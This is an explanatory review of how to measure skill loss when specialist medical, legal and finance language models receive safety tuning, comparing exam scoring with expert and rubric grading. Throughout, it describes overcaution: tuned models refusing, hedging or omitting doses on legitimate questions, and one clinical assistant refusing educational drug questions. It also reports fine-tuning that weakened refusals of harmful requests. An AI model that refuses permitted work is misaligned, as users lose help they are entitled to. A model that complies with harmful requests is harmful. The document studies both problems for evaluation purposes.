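# Exam Accuracy and Expert-Judged Answers as Measures of Skill Loss in Specialist Language Models

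## Specialist models, safety tuning and the choice of a skill measure

A specialist model is a language model that developers have trained further on the material of one profession, such as medicine, law or finance. Many developers then tune the model for safety, so that it declines harmful requests or handles them more carefully. This tuning can reduce the model's professional skill. Developers measure the loss by testing the model before and after safety tuning, usually with a multiple-choice exam and less often by having doctors, lawyers or analysts judge its free-form answers. The two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

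### How a general model becomes a specialist

Building a medical model from scratch makes little economic sense because it also requires huge amounts of non-medical text. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. Developers therefore start from an open general model and add some or all of three stages.

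Continued pretraining trains a general model further on text from the profession, using the same next-word prediction task as its original training. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, gathered about 520 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of legal material for this stage, including court opinions, statutes and company filings. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers, which teaches the model both professional content and the habit of replying like an assistant. In preference training, the developer marks one of two answers to the same request as better and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. Colombo and colleagues used a general model to judge their synthetic legal answers on factual accuracy, relevance and coherence.

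Developers often skip training stages. All ten medical models from 2023 and 2024 that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tabulate went through supervised fine-tuning, but only four went through continued pretraining and five through some form of safety alignment. A stage also does not always raise the professional score. Colombo and colleagues compared their 54-billion-parameter model before and after preference training, and in two of five categories of legal reasoning, scores fell on more tasks than they rose on.

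### Why specialists may refuse less

The general chat models that developers start from already refuse most plainly harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training can make these models refuse fewer such requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but starts to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. It still refuses after the same amount of training on mathematical word problems. Of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, 84 became at least ten percentage points more compliant with harmful requests.

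Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to each original model and applied it unaltered to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation shrank, and it shrank more in models whose refusals had weakened more. So the information that a request is harmful survives fine-tuning but has less effect on the model's response. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar account, in which benign training disrupts a mechanism on the output side, over older explanations based on a few outlying training examples, aggressive training settings or the curvature of the loss landscape.

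It is less clear whether professional data in particular have this effect. Cao and colleagues found that versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tuned on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tuned the same model on MedQA and reported 33% to 38% compliance. The two studies used different test prompts, and Cao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so the training recipe may explain much of the gap.

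Results for finished medical models are just as mixed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got unsafe content in 1.6% of cases. The rate was 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family, but only 4.8% for another medical fine-tune of Llama. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, paired 14 medical models with their general counterparts and gave each model control of a simulated hospital robot. They found no significant overall difference, and the UltraMedical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts in this test. Weakened refusals are therefore a common risk of specialisation, and developers have to check each model for them.

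Professions also have duties that general safety training may not cover. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned the ethical codes of the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute (a body for investment professionals) into 2,635 requests that a model ought to refuse, such as a question about hiding losses from clients. Strong general models could meet basic expectations on these requests, but specialised models often failed. New duties also keep appearing, typically in guidelines or regulations that come without training examples. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) aim to handle this situation in *PolicyAlign*. Safety tuning thus covers a developer's final round of preference training, later training on a new policy, and repairs to a specialist model whose refusals have weakened.

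### The usual report

Papers on safety tuning typically report one safety score and one skill score, each measured before and after tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Its method repairs a specialist model by directly editing the weights to strengthen an activation pattern associated with refusal in the original general model. For a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful medical requests that succeeded fell from 28.78% to 11.56%. Accuracy stayed at 77.5% on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, and at 41.7% on MedMCQA, which contains medical multiple-choice questions. For a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71.83% to 7.04%, while the score on FinanceBench, a test of financial questions, fell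 from 68.0% to 66.7%.

Judging by these figures, the repair appears to cause almost no loss of skill, but Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that it could affect subtle, task-specific capabilities that their benchmarks do not capture. The importance of this caveat depends on the skill axis, the measure of professional competence that a developer weighs against safety.

Skill measures can differ even within one paper. Wu and colleagues, who tuned a general 7-billion-parameter model on safety policies for each profession, measured medical skill with two multiple-choice sets and legal skill with the four-choice part of LEXam, a collection of law exams. For finance, they used FinanceBench and had another language model judge whether each written answer was correct. A two-point drop in the finance score would therefore mean something rather different from a two-point drop in the law score.

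### Three ways to measure professional skill

Exam accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. For a keyed short-answer question, the model writes its own reply, and a grader marks it right or wrong against one reference answer. Expert judgment applies to open-ended questions, which can have many good answers. Practitioners either grade the answers themselves or write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) that a person or another language model applies. The sample questions below are invented.

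| | Multiple-choice exam | Keyed short answer | Expert-judged open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Which blood level can an ACE inhibitor raise? (A) calcium (B) potassium (C) haemoglobin (D) glucose. Key: B | A patient on an ACE inhibitor has a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L. Name the condition. Key: hyperkalaemia | "My father takes ramipril and his potassium came back at 5.9. Should he stop taking it?" |
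| Law | At common law, a bare promise with nothing given in return usually fails for want of (A) capacity (B) consideration (C) legality (D) notice. Key: B | A contract ends 30 days after notice. The client gives notice on 10 April. When does it end? Key: 10 May | "My supplier has missed two delivery dates. Draft a letter that keeps open my right to end the contract." |
| Finance | When market interest rates rise, the price of an existing fixed-rate bond (A) rises (B) falls (C) stays the same (D) doubles. Key: B | Revenue was $400 million and operating income $60 million. What was the operating margin? Key: 15% | "I retire in three years and 90% of my savings are in my employer's shares. What should I do?" |

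All three medical questions require knowing that ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, can raise potassium, but the third requires much more. A doctor would want the reply to treat the result as urgent, ask about symptoms and kidney function, and tell the son whom to call today and what to do about the next dose. If safety tuning has made the model overly cautious about drug questions, it could still pick B and write "hyperkalaemia", but tell the son only that it cannot give medical advice.

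The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks also matters in training. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) built a classifier to sort financial questions by whether a small program could check the answer. It separated calculations and multiple-choice questions from open-ended analysis, and they used only the checkable questions in the part of training that rewards correct answers by rule.

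A measure that uses open-ended questions is expert-judged only if experts assess the answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues scored many of their open-ended medical tasks by how many words an answer shared with a reference text, a method they concede ignores meaning and coherence. Their expert-judged measure was a separate exercise, in which they asked 49 evaluators with medical expertise to choose between pairs of answers to health questions from Reddit.

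### General abilities as a third axis

A legal assistant also needs general abilities, such as following instructions, adding up figures, keeping track of a conversation and perhaps writing code. A model can lose these in either round of training. Developers guard against this during specialisation by mixing in general data. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), on a Chinese legal model, describes a pretraining mix of 20% legal and 80% general text. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues included 400,000 general-purpose examples in a fine-tuning set of two million.

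Safety tuning raises the same worry, called the "alignment tax", which Wu and colleagues define as the degradation of general capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. The size of the loss evidently depends on the training method. In their experiments on general safety, supervised training on safe demonstrations lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a mathematics test from 53.4% to 40.4%, while with their own method it scored 54.2%.

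General abilities can also change when the score on the skill axis barely does. The repaired finance model of Chhabra and colleagues lost 1.3 points on FinanceBench but five points, from 91.0% to 86.0%, on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions. Its score for retaining earlier instructions in multi-turn conversations fell from 29.4% to 13.0%. This second drop deserves little weight alone, since the medical version of the same base model gained about as much, and Chhabra and colleagues found no consistent direction across models. It is still a reason to measure general abilities separately. They can't be fully separated from specialist skill, because a good open-ended answer needs some of them. For example, a lawyer marking the supplier letter would notice if the model had ignored half of the instructions.

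### Skill regression: comparing changes

For any chosen measure, the change in skill is a simple subtraction:

*change = score after safety tuning − score before safety tuning*

Change is measured as after minus before, so a skill regression is negative. Some papers reverse the subtraction. For example, *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) defines a cost as before minus after, so a loss is positive.

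The "before" model has to be the specialist just before safety tuning, because specialisation can itself lower a professional score. Hayrapetyan and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on financial material cut accuracy on FINESSE-Bench, a test that includes questions from financial analyst exams, by 3.2 to 4.0 points. Anyone who compared a safety-tuned version of such a model with the original general model would wrongly attribute that earlier loss to safety tuning.

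A hypothetical clinical model answers 140 of 200 exam questions correctly both before and after safety tuning, so its exam accuracy stays at 70%. Doctors also mark its replies to 50 patient letters, each against ten equally weighted criteria. The replies meet 300 of the 500 criteria before tuning and 250 after, because the tuned model leaves out doses and follow-up times that it used to supply. Its expert-judged score therefore falls from 60% to 50%. A developer comparing the two versions would report no skill loss if they used only the exam, but a loss of ten percentage points if they used only the letters.

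Now add an invented contracts model with a much wider distance between its two scores.

| Invented model | Exam accuracy | Change | Expert judgment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 70% → 70% | 0 | 60% → 50% | −10 |
| Contracts | 85% → 80% | −5 | 45% → 40% | −5 |

A larger gap between a model's exam and expert-judged scores before safety tuning does not necessarily mean that the exam will miss more of any damage. The contracts model initially scores 40 points higher on the exam than with the experts, but both scores fall by five points after tuning. The initial gap may only mean that the lawyers set a harder test. The clinical model initially scores only ten points higher on the exam, yet its two scores change by different amounts.

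A model's scores on two measures can differ even if safety tuning changed both by the same amount. Much of the published evidence comes from comparisons of finished models, for example one that does well on licensing questions and poorly on patient letters. Such comparisons can show that exam accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the letters. Testing whether safety tuning affects the two measures differently requires applying both to the same model before and after tuning.

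Even then, the subtraction can mislead. Five points of exam accuracy are not equivalent to five points on a rubric, so it is safer to compare the directions of the changes than their sizes, and to check whether each change exceeds the noise in its own measure. The scoring must also work equally well on both versions of the model. Paramkusham counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and an early version of the search missed phrases with curly apostrophes. This inflated one model's measured rate of harmful compliance several-fold, so its safety falsely appeared to have collapsed. A change in writing style after tuning could distort a skill score in the same way.

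Comparing a specialist model before and after safety tuning, with the same questions and scoring, raises three questions. If experts rate its open-ended answers lower after tuning, does its exam accuracy fall too? If only one of the two scores changes, which kind of loss caused the change? And can the model lose general abilities while both scores hold steady?

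## What a multiple-choice score records and which losses can change it

Whether exam accuracy falls along with the experts' ratings depends on what kind of loss safety tuning caused and which of several methods the developer uses to get exam answers from the model.

### Three ways to score the same exam

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a developer can score an exam from these probabilities alone. The developer shows the model a question with its lettered options and looks up the probability *q* that the reply would begin with each letter. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, scored models this way on the Spanish residency exam (with numbered options) and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one:

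*p(B) = q(B) / [q(A) + q(B) + q(C) + q(D)]*

The option with the highest *p* counts as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives A 0.02, B 0.60, C 0.10 and D 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other openings such as "The" or "I". Then *p(B)* is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, and the developer records B without having the model write a reply.

Another method compares the full texts of the options. The developer gives the model the question *x*, often without the list of options, and calculates how probable each option is as a continuation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the formula for an option *a* made up of *m* tokens:

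*log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)*

Every extra token lowers the total, which favours short options, so many developers divide the sum by the option's length.

With the third method the model writes a reply, sometimes after some reasoning, and a program or a second model extracts the chosen letter:

*accuracy = replies whose letter matches the key / all questions*

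Developers who use a model through a company's programming interface often have to use this method because many of these interfaces don't reveal the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

The choice of scoring method can change a score by more than 20 points. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on Spanish health exams translated into English. It got 83.15% right when it wrote the number of an option, but 54.15% when they compared the probabilities of the full option texts. They attribute the gap to scoring each option separately, which prevents the model from eliminating alternatives. Scoring by first letter can also give too low a result. On MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, *Look at the Text* (2024) reports 30.2% for Gemma-7b-Inst by first letter and 50.8% by written answer, although the two figures were almost equal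 for one Mistral model.

Even if a developer always uses the same scoring method, tuning that teaches a model to open with "Sure" or a disclaimer could change the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters without changing the answer it would go on to write.

### How refusals can leave the score unchanged

Suppose safety tuning makes a model refuse more often. In the simplest case, it moves a share *r* of the probability to refusal and shrinks every option by the same factor:

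*q′(k) = (1 − r) × q(k)*, for each option *k*

As long as *r* is below 1, the largest probability remains the largest. The rescaled values don't change either, because (1 − *r*) cancels. If *r* is 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.01, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04, and *p(B)* is 0.30/0.40, which is still 0.75. Even if *r* were 0.99, exam accuracy would be the same, although the model would refuse almost every time it had to write a reply.

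The same holds for full option texts, since every option's log-probability changes by the same amount, log(1 − *r*). But if log-probabilities are divided by option length, a two-token option's score falls more than a ten-token option's, so a large rise in refusals could switch some answers to longer options even if the model has lost no knowledge.

Real tuning may not shrink all the options' probabilities evenly, so this derivation shows only that a rise in refusals *can* leave the score unchanged. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that something like this happens. It compared the first-letter answers of six chat models with their written replies. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenario" subject in its written replies, while its letter probabilities still produced an answer. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice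 Question Answering* (2024) reports that the option letters' combined probability was often extremely low, which makes it doubtful whether the most probable letter means much. A developer could guard against this by reporting the combined probability before and after tuning, which falls from 0.80 to 0.40 in the invented example.

When the model writes its answers, the developer has to decide how to count refusals. *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes one analysis that counts failed calls as wrong and another that keeps only questions with valid responses from both systems. If a model refuses a share *r* of questions regardless of difficulty, and gets a share *a* of the others right, the two conventions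 give:

*accuracy over all questions = (1 − r) × a*

*accuracy over answered questions = a*

If *a* is 80% and refusals rise from zero to 5%, the first figure falls to 76% and the second stays at 80%. Both figures are defensible, but a reader needs the refusal rate to interpret either.

Even an exam with written answers probably understates how often a model will refuse real users, because most exam questions don't sound dangerous and the prompt often asks for a single letter. Wang and colleagues found that stricter instructions to answer with a letter generally reduced refusals on opinion-survey questions. Some legal exams are an exception. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test of legal safety, models frequently refused questions about legal rights and obligations, and their accuracy was lower in that category.

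### Guessing and test-taking skill

A model that has forgotten a fact can still pick the right option by luck. Let *k* be the share of questions whose answers a model knows, and suppose it guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its accuracy *A* is then:

*A = k + (1 − k)/4 = 1/4 + 3k/4*

When *k* falls by ten points, *A* falls by only 7.5. On this assumption, the invented clinical model described earlier, which scored 70% on the exam, would answer 60% of the questions without guessing. If tuning cut that share to 50%, its accuracy would fall to 62.5%.

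Some human exams correct for guessing, which plain accuracy does not. The Spanish residency exam gives three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a blank, so a blind guess earns zero points on average. Dividing the total by three gives the number of right answers minus a third of the wrong ones. Under the same assumption of blind guessing, this net score per question is (4*A* − 1)/3, which equals *k*, so a ten-point loss of knowledge would lower it by ten points.

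Assuming blind guessing also underestimates how often language models guess correctly. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that even the least confident answers of their four models were right more than 25% of the time, so the models could gain nothing by leaving questions blank. If a model guesses correctly with probability *g*, its exam score falls by only (1 − *g*) times the loss of knowledge, so a higher *g* makes the same loss harder to see in the score.

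Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested this with an exam on a fictional organ. A physician invented the organ, the Glianorex, along with its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in total. The same models translated the questions into French. The researchers then gave the exam to a range of general models and two medical ones, none of which had been given the textbooks, and scored them by the probabilities they assigned to the options.

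The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered a sample of 100 English questions each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the answer options. Its written reasoning included exam tactics, such as choosing the most specific option or the one that looked most "constructed". The model also applied general facts about real autoimmune diseases to the fictional ones, and sometimes made up facts about the organ.

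If a model's guesses on real questions were right 46.5% of the time, a ten-point loss of knowledge would lower its exam score by about 5.4 points. If they were right 63.8% of the time, the score would fall by 3.6 points. These figures probably understate the drop on a licensing exam. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and the correct options may contain cues that human examiners would avoid, although the two physicians rated the sample's quality at almost seven out of seven. Some of the models' success may also come from sensible medical analogy, a useful skill, but the physicians could have used analogy too, and it didn't help them.

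The two medical models in the study had both trained on medical multiple-choice questions, and both beat their general base model on the English version of the fictional exam, though not on the French one. Specialisation can therefore raise exam scores partly by improving test-taking. If later safety tuning weakens that skill, exam accuracy could fall without any loss of medical knowledge.

A correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and another language model compared the reasons with physicians' published commentary. Between 13% and 38% of correct answers rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason, and the models' confidence did not indicate which answers these were. The exact rates are uncertain because an automated grader made these judgments on only 108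 questions, but a model's reasoning can clearly get somewhat worse without lowering its exam score.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Accuracy combines results from all questions, so gains can cancel losses. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after tuning, and 60 right answers turn wrong while 55 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, although 115 answers have changed between right and wrong. If most of the 60 are about drug doses and most of the 55 are about anatomy, a hospital would care a lot about the change, even though accuracy barely fell.

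In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called changes between right and wrong answers "flips" and studied them in compressed models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The flip count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 43% on MMLU.

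The two kinds of flip nearly balance because the model's wrong answers change more often than its right ones, which offsets each question having three wrong options and only one right one. The margin between the model's top two options is narrower, on average, on questions it gets wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to swap them. For Llama2-70b-chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and in practice somewhat more.

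The compressed models also tended to produce worse writing. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, Llama2-70b-chat scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 in its compressed versions. Some compressed versions of smaller models scored slightly higher than the originals, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading. They also read Llama2-70b-chat's replies and found that those from the 4-bit version were more rambling and often didn't follow instructions, even though its MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's.

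Every flip in a compressed model is unwanted, because the model is supposed to behave exactly like the original. Safety tuning is meant to change behaviour, but not answers about anatomy, so a count of flips is still an easily obtained warning sign. Some flips happen with no change to the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software or changing the batch size.

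The number of flips also determines how precise the comparison is. In the invented example, the net change is −5 questions with a standard error of about √115, or 10.7, so the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is roughly −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. A developer who reports "no significant loss" on 1,000 questions could easily have missed a loss of two percentage points.

### Refusals and quality in open answers

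Open-ended answers don't allow a refusal to disappear from the score in the same way. If a refusal of a legitimate request is worth nothing, the average usefulness of a model's replies is:

*usefulness = (1 − r) × quality*

where *r* is the share of requests it refuses and *quality* is the average grade of the replies it does give, from 0 to 1. Suppose tuning raises refusals from 2% to 20% and lowers quality from 0.70 to 0.68. Usefulness falls from 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 to 0.80 × 0.68 = 0.544, a loss of about a fifth. Refusals account for 0.126 of the 0.142 drop and lower quality for only 0.016. An exam scored by letter probabilities could miss the larger part entirely. So could experts, if the developer sends them only the replies in which the model answered.

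Counting a refusal as zero is a simplification. A reply that declines to advise on a potassium result but tells the son to ring the clinic today has some value and might earn a few points under a rubric.

### Labelling the wrong options by risk

An ordinary exam treats all wrong answers alike. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, built a radiology exam that separates them. RadSaFE-200 has 200 questions with four or five options each, 865 options in all. Before any model took the exam, a radiologist judged whether choosing each option could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on it. The radiologist labelled 289 options, a third of the total, as high-risk. For each answer:

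*high-risk error = 1 if the answer is wrong and the chosen option is high-risk, otherwise 0*

The rate is the average over all 200 questions. Stricter labels mark options that directly support an unsafe recommendation, and others mark options that contradict a short written explanation of the case.

Wind and colleagues gave the exam to 34 models under six conditions. With no outside material, the models averaged 73.5% accuracy and 12.0% high-risk errors, so about 45% of their wrong answers were high-risk. When the models received passages from a single search, accuracy was 76.0% and high-risk errors were 9.6%. When they instead received a report from a multi-step research pipeline, accuracy was higher, at 78.1%, but so were high-risk errors, at 10.3%. The high-risk share of wrong answers was therefore about 47% with the report, compared with 40% with the single search.

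These comparisons vary the material given to the models and involve no safety tuning, but a developer could apply the same labels to a model's answers before and after tuning. This would detect a change from a harmless wrong answer to a harmful one, which neither accuracy nor the usual count of flips measures.

A reply with no valid option counts as wrong but carries no risk label, so a model that refuses more will seem to make fewer high-risk errors. The labels are also partly a matter of opinion, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of options for high risk. The change in the high-risk error rate between two versions of a model should be more trustworthy than either rate alone, because both versions are scored with the same labels. The test has 200 questions, so each percentage point is only two answers.

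### Which losses should change an exam score

On exams with written answers, a model that fails to follow instructions can lose marks even when it knows the answer, because the scoring program can't match the form of its response. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, found that exact matching had marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key was "entire_limb". This problem is more likely with short answers than with single letters, but tuning that makes a model wordier could cause similar failures in a multiple-choice exam.

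The examples in the table below are invented.

| Loss after tuning | Example | Exam scored by option probabilities | Exam scored by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model no longer knows that ramipril can raise potassium | Falls, but by three quarters of the loss or less, because of guessing | Same |
| Reasoning | It knows the facts but combines them wrongly in a complicated case | May fall on multi-step questions; bad reasoning can still lead to the right option | Same, though the written steps allow a grader to check the reasoning |
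| Refusal | It declines to discuss a prescription | No change if all options shrink evenly | Falls if the model refuses exam questions and refusals count as wrong |
| Hedging | It surrounds sound advice with warnings until the advice is hard to find | Little or no change | Falls only if the model won't commit to an option |
| Omission | It leaves out the dose or the follow-up date | No change | No change |
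| Instruction following | It ignores the requested format or half of the request | Little change, unless a new opening style disturbs the letter probabilities | Falls if the program can't find a valid letter |

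## How experts and automated graders mark free-form answers

A doctor who reads a model's whole reply can mark it down for missing doses, needless hedging and ignored instructions, which may not change an exam score. Whether these faults lower the published score depends on how the test converts the doctor's judgment into a number and how well an automated grader can reproduce that judgment.

### Scales, choices and rubrics

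Experts using a rating scale give each answer a number, either for overall quality or for separate qualities such as accuracy and clarity. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel rated the physicians' and models' replies for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians across these criteria. Ratings can reflect problems that nobody listed in advance. But one doctor may give four out of five to an answer that another gives three, and a developer who sees a rating fall from 4.1 to 3.8 can't tell from the number what the model has lost.

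In a blinded comparison, an expert sees two answers without knowing which model wrote each, and picks the better one. Kocaman (2025) had doctors compare GPT-4o with medical models in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, using 500 newly written cases and judging factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. The doctors preferred an 8-billion-parameter medical model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o, though the models performed about equally on open-ended medical questions. Kocaman works for the company that trained the preferred model, so an independent replication would be useful.

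This design works well for comparing a specialist model before and after tuning, with one answer from each version. If tuning made no difference, the tuned version should win about half the time, counting a tie as half a win. Blinding may fail if every tuned answer opens with the same disclaimer. A doctor may also prefer the tuned answer for its safety advice even though it omits a dose that the original answer included, and the doctor's choice alone won't show that omission.

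A rubric divides the grading of an answer into smaller judgments. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric "atomic" when each criterion is a yes-or-no statement about the answer. Their main medical example is HealthBench.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and many later medical tests build on it. It has 5,000 conversations, largely model-generated, in which the user may be a patient or a clinician. The grading criteria come from 262 physicians, who have practised in 60 countries according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

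Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should contain, and negative points penalise something it should not. The score of one answer is:

*score = points of all criteria the answer meets / sum of all positive points available*

If a rubric offers 20 positive points, and an answer earns 14 of them but also meets a criterion worth −8, it scores (14 − 8)/20, or 30%. An answer scores below zero if its penalties exceed the points it earns. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and that average is limited to the range 0 to 1.

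Physicians could not mark every new model on tens of thousands of criteria, so OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the automated grader. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks that criterion as met or not met.

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. It summarised agreement with macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", the formula is:

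*F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)*

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is more informative than plain agreement because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, roughly how well physicians matched one another.

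### What later versions changed

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the test's mostly synthetic conversations with ones that physicians wrote while using ChatGPT for Clinicians. Its 525 tasks, selected from a pool of 15,079, cover consultations about care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. In about a third of the tasks, a physician deliberately tried to make the model fail. Physicians in the matching specialty also answered every task, with web access and no time limit. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports scores of 43.7% for the physicians' answers, 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

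These rubrics are much shorter, with about two criteria per task, so a changed verdict on one criterion can move an answer's score by half or more. The short list is also less likely to capture a loss that the physicians did not expect.

Zheng and colleagues took the opposite approach in their Chinese test of 2,500 cases, which has 30 criteria for every case, all with equal weight. They also set a threshold. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 10.19 criteria on average. A model's answer that meets *s* criteria therefore earns:

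*credit = (s − 9) / 21* if *s* is at least 10, otherwise 0

This stops a model from earning credit for scattered fragments of good answers. It would also hide some losses of skill, since an answer that met nine criteria before safety tuning and four afterwards would score zero both times. A developer using such a test should also report the share of criteria met.

### When a referral replaces the dosing advice

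In the invented letter from earlier, a son writes about his father, who takes ramipril and has a potassium of 5.9. In this example, a physician writes the rubric below, and safety tuning has taught the model to add emergency advice and avoid discussing doses.

| Criterion | Points | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the result is too high and needs action today | +6 | Met | Met |
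| Asks about kidney function and other medicines | +3 | Met | Met |
| Explains what to do about the next dose and how doctors usually adjust it | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Lists symptoms that call for a visit to the emergency department | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Warns against potassium-based salt substitutes | +1 | Not met | Not met |
| Says that the result can wait for the next routine appointment | −8 | Not met | Not met |
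| **Score** | | **14/20 = 70%** | **14/20 = 70%** |

The total score doesn't change, although the answer no longer tells the son what to do about tonight's tablet. Like exam accuracy, an open-ended score can hide a loss when a gain cancels it. The added emergency advice is a real improvement, but it is the kind that safety tuning is meant to produce, and a developer who plots this score on the skill axis would count that gain as professional skill.

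Medical rubrics measure both safety and skill by design. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes HealthBench as an evaluation of both health performance and safety, and recognising an emergency is indeed part of a doctor's skill. When a developer plots safety against skill and some of the same behaviour counts on both axes, safety tuning can appear to reduce skill less than it did, or even to increase it.

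General cautious behaviour may also be easier for models to produce than clinical detail. Zheng and colleagues found that answers from 11 models met 60.2% of generic criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance, but only 38.8% of criteria on the clinical content of the case, and the gap appeared in every model.

Rubrics can also penalise too much caution. Zheng and colleagues' physicians worked from criteria that included penalties for over-refusal (needlessly declining or hedging a legitimate request), such as giving a generic disclaimer instead of a substantive answer. Cruz and Rey-Blanco saw a large penalty of this kind when they built a clinical assistant with a component that checked drugs against the patient's condition. They first applied the check only to writing tasks, such as discharge leaflets. When they extended it to every task, the assistant began refusing educational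 questions that mentioned drugs, and its HealthBench Professional score fell by 13.8 points. They measured this drop on only 50 tasks. Scaling their sampling error for all 525 tasks to a sample of 50 gives about seven points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

### Splitting the score

A developer can separate the gains from the losses by calculating a score for each group of criteria:

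*group score = points earned in the group / positive points available in the group*

In the ramipril example, dosing falls from 5/5 to 0/5, emergency advice rises from 0/5 to 5/5, and everything else stays at 9/10.

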